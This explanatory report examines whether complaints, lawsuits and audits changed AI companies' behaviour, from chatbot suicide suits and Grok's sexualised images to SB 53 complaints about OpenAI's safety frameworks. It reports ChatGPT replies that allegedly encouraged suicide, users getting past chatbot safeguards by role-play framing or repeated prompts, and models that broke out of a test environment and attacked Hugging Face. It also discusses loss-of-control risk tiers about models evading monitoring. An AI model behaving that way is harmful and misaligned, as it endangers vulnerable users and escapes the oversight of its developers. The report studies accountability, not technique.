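Ten days later, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. OpenAI had already tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, before any of the twelve suits were filed, but restored it for paying customers after many of them complained. The lawsuits may have made OpenAI more eager to retire the model, but the company clearly wanted to replace it anyway.

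The coordinated proceeding has kept growing. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one by the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. His family says that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT persuaded him over three months that life was suffering.

### Florida and other states sue OpenAI

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of deceptive and unfair trade practices and of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. A court can order a nuisance ended, so this claim might cover the product's design as well as its advertising. The state wants an injunction and money. It specifies only that the amount is more than $50,000, which establishes which court can hear the case but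 gives little indication of what OpenAI might have to pay.

Florida's deception claim is that OpenAI's adverts failed to warn that ChatGPT can be wrong. OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as a help with farming, health care and business, and Altman promoted GPT-5 as a team of "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state cites research in which AI assistants made errors in about 45% of answers about the news, but that figure combines several companies' products. ChatGPT also displays a notice that it can make mistakes, so the court may have to decide whether a notice inside the product makes up for the lack of one in the adverts.

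The public nuisance claim covers much more, including help for mass shooters, encouragement of suicide and the loss of critical thinking. Florida will have to connect these very different harms to the same conduct by OpenAI.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints, which the states had coordinated but filed separately. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded promises of safety, particularly to parents. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and raise concerns about AI agents that commit computer crimes. California sued OpenAI separately in November.

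The cases are in different state courts, so OpenAI could win one and lose another. A family can accept a confidential settlement for money, but an attorney general can insist on changes for every user in the state.

### What the companies argue, and what courts have said

In court papers described in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025), OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death and blames his misuse of the product. It says that he had thought about suicide for years, consulted other sources, got around safeguards by pretending to write about a character, and received more than a hundred suggestions to seek help. His parents could answer that a safe product would not let a teenager get past its safeguards so easily.

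Cause is hard to prove in these cases because many people already in distress use ChatGPT. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. At 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. Some of them would die by suicide even if ChatGPT did no harm, so a family has to show that ChatGPT's replies made a difference in its particular case.

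OpenAI also disputes that product liability law applies. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the company calls ChatGPT a "software based service" rather than a product. OpenAI has also invoked Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for material that other people post. That defence may not fit a chatbot well, because OpenAI's own model writes the replies.

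The most important ruling so far came in May 2025, when Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims in the Garcia case go ahead. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her decision that the Character.AI app was a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. A claim over a missing age check would probably be about the design, while one over a character's opinion about death would be about ideas, though lawyers could still argue that the design made such replies likely.

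Conway also kept Google and the two founders in the case. Tech Justice Law considered the decision on the founders especially important because it meant executives at other companies might be sued personally over products they had helped design. But Conway was deciding only whether the claims could proceed, and had not yet weighed evidence from both sides.

Character.AI had also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the lawsuit. A chatbot has no constitutional rights of its own, but its users may have a right to receive what it writes, and Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' rights. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She left the question open, although some press accounts say she rejected the free speech defence, and the settlement means she will not decide it in Garcia. An appeals court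 could well hold that chatbot output is speech, since people read chatbot replies for their ideas much as they read books.

Other rulings against OpenAI have dealt with narrower questions. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that a similar state case was no reason to dismiss or pause a federal suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut, and he accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law, Courthouse News reported. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

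### Sexualised images made with Grok

In August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, a tool for making pictures and short videos, with a "spicy" setting for sexual content. A journalist at The Verge found that it produced topless videos of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. The Consumer Federation of America and other groups then asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate. They warned that abuse would spread if xAI let users apply the setting to photographs they uploaded. The FTC is not known to have acted, and Grok kept the setting.

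In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit pictures that other people had posted. Many users asked it to show women, and sometimes children, in bikinis or even less clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, so the totals are approximate, but they would still be very large even if the estimates were far off.

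Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January 2026. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. Elon Musk, who controls xAI and X, accused critics of wanting to suppress free speech.

X first limited Grok's image tools on its platform to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that the Grok account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It said it would also block such images in the rest of Grok wherever they were illegal. The company said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

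The announced restrictions left large gaps. Reuters reporters tested Grok after the announcement, telling it in many prompts that the people in the photographs had not consented. Grok still produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, and in 29 of 43 when the reporters tried again later in January. The reporters chose the prompts, so these figures aren't failure rates for ordinary use.

The images also led to private lawsuits. Women depicted in sexual deepfakes filed a proposed class action, and in September 2026 a federal judge in California refused to pause it or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The women still have to prove their claims.

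### The request to withdraw Sora 2

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that had also joined the therapist-bot complaint, wrote to OpenAI in November 2025. It asked the company to take its video generator, Sora 2, off the market until it had better safeguards against deepfakes. OpenAI had launched Sora 2 six weeks earlier, and users had quickly filled its app with realistic videos of celebrities and dead public figures.

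OpenAI had already made some concessions before Public Citizen's letter. It stopped allowing videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate asked it to, and promised stronger protection for performers after the actor Bryan Cranston and his union objected. These complainants had asked for specific changes, while Public Citizen wanted the whole product withdrawn. OpenAI kept Sora 2 available.

Four months later, in March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing the Sora app. Press reports attributed the decision to the app's running costs and OpenAI's wish to focus on other products. Public Citizen got something close to what it had asked for in its letter, but the letter was apparently not the reason.

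### Why these cases moved quickly

OpenAI launched parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued it, while the FTC took 13 months to announce a settlement over Google Buzz. One difference is that with the chatbots, journalists and legislators could see exactly who had suffered. Parents told a Senate committee about their children in September 2025, and OpenAI announced plans to estimate users' ages a few hours before the hearing.

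The Grok cases also suggest that complaints are more likely to bring change when there are identifiable victims. The Consumer Federation of America described the danger in August, but xAI imposed its main limits only after large numbers of women had found altered pictures of themselves. The therapist-bot complaint, which focused more on a practice than on a particular tragedy, had less visible results than the Raine suit.

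Plaintiffs also had unusually good evidence, because chatbot conversations leave a written record. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes a message ChatGPT sent Shamblin at about 4 a.m. on the day he died, in which it appeared to accept his decision and say goodbye. The job applicants in the Workday case had no comparable record.

Courts can obtain chat logs quickly. In April 2026 a woman asked a judge to keep an alleged stalker off ChatGPT. The judge kept the man's account blocked and gave OpenAI until 17 April to hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had already suspended the account the day before she sued.

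The families who sued could also rely on existing product liability, negligence and consumer protection law, so they did not have to wait for new rules. California has since added a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026 and gives injured users the right to sue.

Politicians in both US parties also supported action to protect children. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Senate bill on companion chatbots. When President Trump called for limits on state AI laws in December 2025, he made an exception for child safety. Companies therefore could not expect a change of government to end the political pressure over this issue.

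Rules that pass quickly and with political agreement can still be bad. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that blanket bans could cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose, who works at a technology policy think tank, prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. But parental controls may do little for a teenager whose parents are part of the problem, and a ban might take away a source of support. No known published study has measured whether Character.AI's ban or OpenAI's controls have reduced self-harm.

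## How can one tell whether a complaint caused a change?

A complaint caused a change if, without it, the company would have changed less, later or not at all. Nobody can observe what the company would have done, so the evidence is always indirect. Companies usually face several other pressures at about the same time, as Character.AI did before it closed its open-ended chats to minors. Press coverage, new laws, employees, customers and the company's own plans can all cause a change that a campaign group later counts as a victory.

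### Why success stories mislead

Suppose a group complains about 50 companies in a year, and none of the complaints has any effect. One company in ten drops the disputed feature anyway, because it costs too much or a better one is ready. The group can then truthfully announce that five companies dropped a feature after it complained, and few people will hear about the other 45.

Researchers face a version of the same problem, because they need cases with enough documents to study. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) examined 40 campaigns to get rid of an algorithm and found that 24 (60%) had succeeded, counting a product as abandoned if even one of its users had dropped it. They chose their cases to understand how campaigns unfold, not to estimate a success rate. Xiao and colleagues found that only 4% of the AI incidents they studied ended in abandonment,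 but most incidents never lead to a campaign. A group therefore can't use either figure to estimate how likely its next complaint is to work.

Some influence goes unrecorded. A company may quietly fix a problem after a lawyer's letter, or cancel a feature because a competitor got into trouble over a similar one. Companies that expect to be sued have a good reason not to disclose why they made such changes.

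### Four tests

Timing is the easiest thing to check. A complaint can only have caused a change that the company decided on afterwards, so the date of the decision matters more than the date of the announcement. Timing can rule out influence more easily than it can prove it. For example, noyb's complaint about Grok came four days too late to explain X's suspension of training. Even when a change soon follows public criticism, it can have several explanations. Johnson and colleagues describe how Oregon's human services department halted a four-year pilot of a tool for predicting child abuse two weeks after an Associated Press story about it. A US senator had contacted the department right after the story, so both the story and the senator may have influenced the decision.

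It also helps to compare what the group demanded with what the company did. If the sleep-app company starts deleting recordings after thirty days, as the consumer group asked, the match is close. If it only rewrites its privacy policy, the evidence that the complaint caused the change is weaker. Specific demands provide better evidence than vague ones, because almost any new safeguard would satisfy a demand to "be safer".

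The company's own documents can establish whether a complaint caused a change, but outsiders rarely see internal emails unless a lawsuit makes them public. Public statements are less reliable. Pi and colleagues describe how an executive at the eating-disorder charity accused a user of inventing her complaint about its chatbot, and the charity acknowledged the problem only after more evidence and public scrutiny. A statement deserves more weight when it is awkward for the company, such as an admission that critics affected a decision it had presented as its own idea. Johnson and colleagues found that relatively few organisations explained why they had abandoned an algorithm, and suspect that some had unstated reasons, such as pressure from shareholders or poor financial forecasts.

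Official filings rarely show whether a complaint caused a change. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to the reports that companies must file with the US securities regulator. Only 1% of the incidents were followed by a revision that referred to the incident, and the companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. These filings cover risks that matter to investors, so a company could fix a product without mentioning the fix in them.

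The most informative test is to compare the company with similar ones that nobody complained about. Suppose a sleep app starts deleting recordings after a complaint. If three rivals do the same that month because an app store has changed its rules, the complaint probably made little difference. The evidence that the complaint caused the change is much stronger if only the company that faced it changes. Such comparisons are rare, partly because a prominent complaint can also worry rivals into changing.

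### HireVue and facial analysis

HireVue's software records job interviews and helps employers rank the candidates. For years it analysed facial expressions as well as answers. On 6 November 2019, EPIC complained to the FTC that HireVue deceived candidates by denying that it used facial recognition, and treated them unfairly by scoring them with secret algorithms (*Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief*, 2019). The deception claim depended on a broad FTC definition of facial recognition that includes software for reading expressions. HireVue's denial referred partly to the narrower use of identifying people.

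In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis. The FTC had taken no public action. EPIC (2021) reported the change under the headline "HireVue, Facing FTC Complaint From EPIC, Halts Use of Facial Recognition", which implies a connection between the complaint and the decision but does not state one.

HireVue announced the change fourteen months after EPIC's complaint, but it had stopped using the feature in March 2020, four months after the complaint, according to *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, an article from SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. Press coverage, however, began before the complaint. EPIC's *In re HireVue* lists coverage in the Financial Times and the Guardian from October 2019, and WBUR (2019) discussed the software on national radio two days before the complaint. In the Washington Post, *A face-scanning algorithm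 increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (Harwell, 2019) reported that outside experts found the software "profoundly disturbing".

HireVue's change only partly matched what the complaint demanded. The company dropped the feature that had drawn the most criticism, but it kept analysing speech, intonation and behaviour, and it did not publish its algorithms. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told SHRM that pauses and tone of voice were small factors and that the company was reviewing them for bias.

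HireVue gave two accounts of its reasons. In a press release, HireVue (2021) said it had acted "proactively" after internal research, and that software had become so much better at analysing language that facial data no longer added significant value. Zuloaga told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that nonverbal data usually contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. EPIC had cited a company estimate that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score. Both estimates could be right, because a feature can make up a large part of the score and still add little predictive power if it mostly repeats what the candidate's words already indicate.

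The chief executive, Kevin Parker, was more open about the criticism in interviews. Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reports that he acknowledged public outcry was part of the decision. He said facial analysis had added some value for customers, but "it wasn't worth the concern". Parker had little to gain from admitting this, so his statement is better evidence that outside pressure had an influence than the press release is that it had none. But he was talking about public concern in general, not EPIC's complaint.

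A new Illinois law is another possible cause. It required employers to get candidates' consent before using AI to analyse their video interviews. When EPIC complained, Bloomberg Law noted that the law would take effect in January 2020. That date falls between the complaint and the removal, so the timing doesn't show whether the complaint or the law led to the change. However, the law covered the analysis of speech as well as faces, so it doesn't explain why HireVue dropped only the facial analysis.

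HireVue also commissioned an audit from O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing and released the results on the day it announced the change. The audit probably did not cause the change, since HireVue described the removal as independent of it. The auditors examined one type of assessment, for people early in their careers, and concluded that it worked "as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". They also recommended checking how the software treated different accents. The audit may itself have been a response to the criticism. Raji and colleagues list HireVue among companies that critics accused of focusing on fairness while drawing attention away from harder questions, such as whether the product works.

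The complaint may also have influenced HireVue through its customers, which would not have required any action by the FTC. In January 2020, National Law Review's *EPIC Files Complaint with FTC Regarding AI-Based Facial Scanning Software* (2020) told employers about the case and advised them to investigate such products before buying and to audit them for bias. No public evidence shows that employers then put pressure on HireVue.

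EPIC's complaint probably added to the public concern that Parker described, and that concern made it easier for HireVue to drop a feature of little value. It is unclear how much the complaint contributed beyond the press coverage, and no published study appears to have compared HireVue with rival vendors that did not face a complaint.

### Companies named in an audit and companies left out

The best-known study with a comparison group concerns Gender Shades, the research on facial analysis that later featured in the campaign against police use. Gender Shades was an audit rather than a complaint, but like a complaint it put pressure on companies by publicly naming them. In May 2017 the researchers tested how well software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii could tell men from women in photographs of members of parliament. They sent the companies the results that December and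 published them in February 2018.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named. The three companies named in that audit had all released new versions within seven months. Their error rates had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women, and by between 5.7 and 8.3 points overall. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

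The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates, in percentage points, changed as follows.

| Company | Named in the original audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |

The results do well on the other tests too. The improvements came after the companies received the findings and were largest for the group the audit had highlighted. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several competitors at once helped, because none wanted to be left behind.

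The study's main weakness is that it has no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, so readers cannot tell whether those companies also improved without being named. If Amazon's gap was 45 points in 2017, it narrowed by almost 14 points, nearly as much as IBM's. If it was 31 points, Amazon made no progress. The comparison group is also small, with only two companies, and the researchers did not choose them at random. They picked Amazon because it promoted its software to the police, and Kairos partly because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, so the original audit may have influenced Kairos as well.

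The test also covered a narrow task, telling men from women, so better results do not show that the software became better at recognising individuals. The companies did not have the photographs, but the original paper contained enough information to recreate the set, so they could have tuned their software to it. IBM's efforts to improve also caused a new problem, because it built a more diverse set of faces from Flickr users' photographs without their consent.

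Retellings often omit these qualifications. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) presents Gender Shades as an example of an audit that "pressured companies to act" and led to fairer AI. That may well be true, particularly for IBM and Microsoft, but the comparison with Amazon and Kairos is too weak to prove it.

### Later research on outside pressure

Later studies cover more cases but lack a comparison group. Johnson and colleagues found that organisations responded faster to widely seen criticism, and that disputes settled in private were less likely to end with a fix or the algorithm's removal. Zoom, for example, did not answer complaints that its virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin until one post went viral. The company then invited the post's author to a private call, which left other users unaware of what it had promised. But the most serious problems may also attract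 the most attention, so the severity of the harm may explain some of the faster responses.

They also found that court cases and official enforcement took much longer than voluntary decisions, often several years. In Idaho, the lawyers for Medicaid recipients spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time before reaching a settlement. But court cases leave rulings and agreements that show who demanded what, which is one reason influence is easier to establish in lawsuits than in letter-writing campaigns.

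Pi and colleagues add that a campaign can change a product without helping the people who complained, as when Character.AI restricted minors' chats while the families' lawsuits were still pending. An evaluation based only on verdicts and compensation would miss such a change.

Showing that a complaint caused a change does not show that the change helped people. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system that Meta built after its 2022 settlement with the Justice Department. The system reduced differences in who saw ads, but it raised advertisers' cost per person reached, so a given budget bought fewer views of ads for opportunities such as housing. This drawback was avoidable, because the researchers designed an alternative that showed these ads to more people in every group at a lower cost.

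No published study appears to have compared a large number of companies that faced complaints with similar companies that did not. Until someone does this, most claims of influence will rest on the timing of a change, how closely it matches the complaint's demands, and what companies choose to disclose.

### Grading the main cases

In the table, "strong" means a binding document or a statement by the recipient ties the change to the outsiders' action, and no other cause explains it equally well. "Partial" means the outsiders probably contributed, but something else could account for much of the change. "Weak" means the change came before the outsiders acted or has a better explanation. The grades concern the evidence of influence, not how much good the change did. The table omits cases without a clear change, such as the GPT-4 complaint and the six-month pause letter.

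| Change | Evidence of influence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook limits targeting of housing and job ads, 2019 | Strong | Facebook accepted the limits in a settlement with the groups |
| Clearview accepts a US ban on most private access, 2022 | Strong | The ban is in its settlement with the groups, though it had already ended such access |
| Dutch government ends SyRI work, 2020 | Strong | Official minutes cite the ruling that the coalition won |
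| Home Office drops its visa tool, 2020 | Strong | It announced the decision in a letter to the challengers' lawyers |
| IBM and Microsoft reduce facial analysis errors, 2018 | Strong | Both cited the audit, and the group it highlighted gained most |
| FTC orders against Google and Facebook, 2011 | Partial | The charges overlapped with EPIC's complaints, but the FTC did not say what prompted them |
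| YouTube changes children's videos, 2020 | Partial | The FTC thanked the groups for information, but regulators had evidence of their own |
| Meta pauses AI training in Europe, 2024 | Partial | Ireland's regulator had already raised objections |
| Italy blocks DeepSeek, 2025 | Partial | The order resembled the groups' request, but the regulator may already have been preparing to act |
| HireVue drops facial analysis, 2020 | Partial | Its chief executive cited public concern, which the press had also raised |
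| Facebook pauses Instagram for children, 2021 | Partial | The groups made the demand early, but a leak and a Senate hearing better explain the timing |
| Three companies limit police facial recognition, 2020 | Partial | Critics had supplied the demand, but Amazon refused it until the mass protests |
| England drops its grading algorithm, 2020 | Partial | Legal threats, a petition and Scotland's reversal came almost together |
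| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors, 2025 | Partial | Lawsuits coincided with press reports and official pressure |
| OpenAI adds parental controls, 2025 | Partial | The launch came 34 days after the Raine suit, but planning had probably begun earlier |
| X suspends some Grok training, 2024 | Weak | X agreed to this before noyb complained |
| ChatGPT stops calling Holmen a murderer, 2025 | Weak | OpenAI had added web search before the complaint |
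| xAI limits Grok's image editing, 2026 | Weak | An earlier complaint had no visible effect, and the limits followed a public outcry and official inquiries |
| OpenAI closes the Sora app, 2026 | Weak | Press reports pointed to costs and other priorities |

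## What have complaints about frontier AI safety achieved so far?

The clearest result so far came in 2025, when OpenAI dropped a plan to end its nonprofit parent's control after civil society groups petitioned two attorneys general. Complaints under SB 53, California's law on frontier models, have achieved less. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety rules with four releases in 2026, and no penalty for any of them is publicly known.

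A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models of its time. Complaints about such models mostly concern disasters that haven't happened, so complainants don't have evidence like the chat logs that helped the Raine family. They usually have to argue from documents the company published.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The San Francisco Public Press counted five such companies when the governor signed the law: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

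The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires each of these companies to publish and follow a safety framework. This is the developer's own set of rules for how to assess severe risks and which safeguards each level of risk requires. When a company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under the framework and their results. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

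The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. If a model helped 200 separate fraudsters steal $10 million each, the losses would total $2 billion but fall outside the definition, because no single theft came near $1 billion.

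Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Two of the four kinds of incident count only if someone is killed or injured. One of these is loss of control, in which a model acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer cannot promptly stop it. A model that escaped and broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone might therefore not be reportable, unless it did more than $1 billion in damage or had deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

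The same gap affects stolen models. An earlier draft required companies to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if the theft could lead to safety risks. The final law requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model could train away its safeguards. A report made only after someone was hurt would be of little use.

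### Who can enforce it

Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and the law does not specify how to count violations. Civil society groups cannot sue under the law over a missing framework or a broken promise. It allows private lawsuits only by employees whose company punishes them for reporting certain dangers or violations.

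The public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public, and it doesn't have to reply. A group can't check whether a company reported an incident, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027. The law provides no procedure for complaints that a company broke its own framework, so a group has to write to the attorney general or go to the press.

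SB 53 penalises a company for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow its framework. A company that did all four would owe nothing under SB 53, even after a disaster. The San Francisco Public Press therefore misread the law when it divided the $1 million maximum penalty by 50 victims and got $20,000 per life. Victims could still sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law, because SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact.

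An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone much further, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and let the attorney general seek injunctions and damages. If a model caused harm, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, a first penalty could have been $100 million.

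Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, left these provisions out of the second. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes him summing up the change as "No liability." Legislators then weakened SB 53 by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The audits would have mattered most to outside groups, because an auditor could have checked promises that those groups cannot.

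### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

The first public allegation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes it as the first release the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity, though OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

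The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety promises, said that under OpenAI's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, this rating also required safeguards against misalignment. These safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety work. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them, which would violate the framework and therefore SB 53.

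OpenAI denied this. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the company said these safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report.

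The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't be sure the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped public tests of how well AI completes tasks on its own. OpenAI had said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, the top lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Calvin was not neutral, because Encode had sponsored SB 53, but Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. That article is also written from the Midas Project's side.

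The timing of the clarification is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. SB 53 lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If OpenAI thought the safeguards should depend on autonomy, it could have amended the framework before the release instead of explaining its interpretation in the safety report. An honest misreading might not excuse it either. SB 53 has a good-faith exception for misleading statements but not for failing to follow a framework, although a court could take honesty into account when setting the penalty.

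The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public ruling has settled what the framework required. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment, and Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether the company had put the misalignment safeguards in place. The February complaint therefore identified a plausible weakness five months before that incident, but had led to no known correction.

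### Missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which states that it is the company's official framework under SB 53. It also summarises how OpenAI meets the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains in use, but OpenAI says it covers practices that may go beyond legal requirements. A group that catches OpenAI breaking the Preparedness Framework may now find it harder to show that the company has broken the law.

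The new framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes three tiers of capability for all except manipulation. For loss of control, a Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow situations that testers have set up. A Tier 2 model can do complex work about as well as a human expert and reliably evade several detection methods. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control. A published tier would therefore show whether OpenAI believed its monitoring still worked.

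In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times by publishing no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July or GPT-6 Astra that month. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the safety reports for these models mentioned no tiers and had no sections matching the four categories. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said that companies can choose their rules under SB 53 but then have to follow them.

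OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. OpenAI had tested the models under that framework and rated GPT-6 Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity.

OpenAI could argue that it never promised to publish a tier for every category in every system card, the safety report it issues with each model. In the framework, OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". The framework also allows OpenAI to publish details in system cards "or in other reporting".

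The allegation is weakest on manipulation, because OpenAI had said it was still developing a method for assessing that risk, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation. The missing cyber tier may be mostly a difference in labels, since the "critical" rating Forlini describes closely resembles Tier 3.

Loss of control is harder for OpenAI to explain. In the framework, OpenAI says it currently estimates how likely and severe this risk is, and SB 53 requires a company to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. It does cover AI self-improvement, which OpenAI counts as one source of the risk, but testing whether a model can improve itself doesn't show whether it can hide from its monitors. If OpenAI assessed loss of control for these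 models, it should have published a summary, and if it didn't, it may have failed to follow its framework.

Even if the attorney general proved everything the Midas Project alleged, the penalty would be small. The maximum would be $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing category in each release does. The larger sum would be less than 0.002% of OpenAI's value, which Gallagher puts at $730 billion.

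The complaint is not publicly known to have led OpenAI to add tiers to the three reports or rewrite the framework. California subpoenaed OpenAI about two weeks after the complaint, but the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) connects the subpoena to an investigation already announced in August, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI software. The state sued in November, and the first page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, not SB 53.

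### When a company writes its own rules

Both allegations depend heavily on how the company worded its promise, so the law gives careful companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to publish a risk tier for every new model in four categories, including loss of control, and another promises to "consider relevant risks as appropriate". If neither publishes anything about loss of control, an outsider can show that the first broke its promise but would struggle to show that the second did.

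Gallagher argues that Anthropic has already responded to this incentive. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026, Anthropic also removed the policy's commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Neither step is an obvious violation of SB 53, so there was little for a complainant to report.

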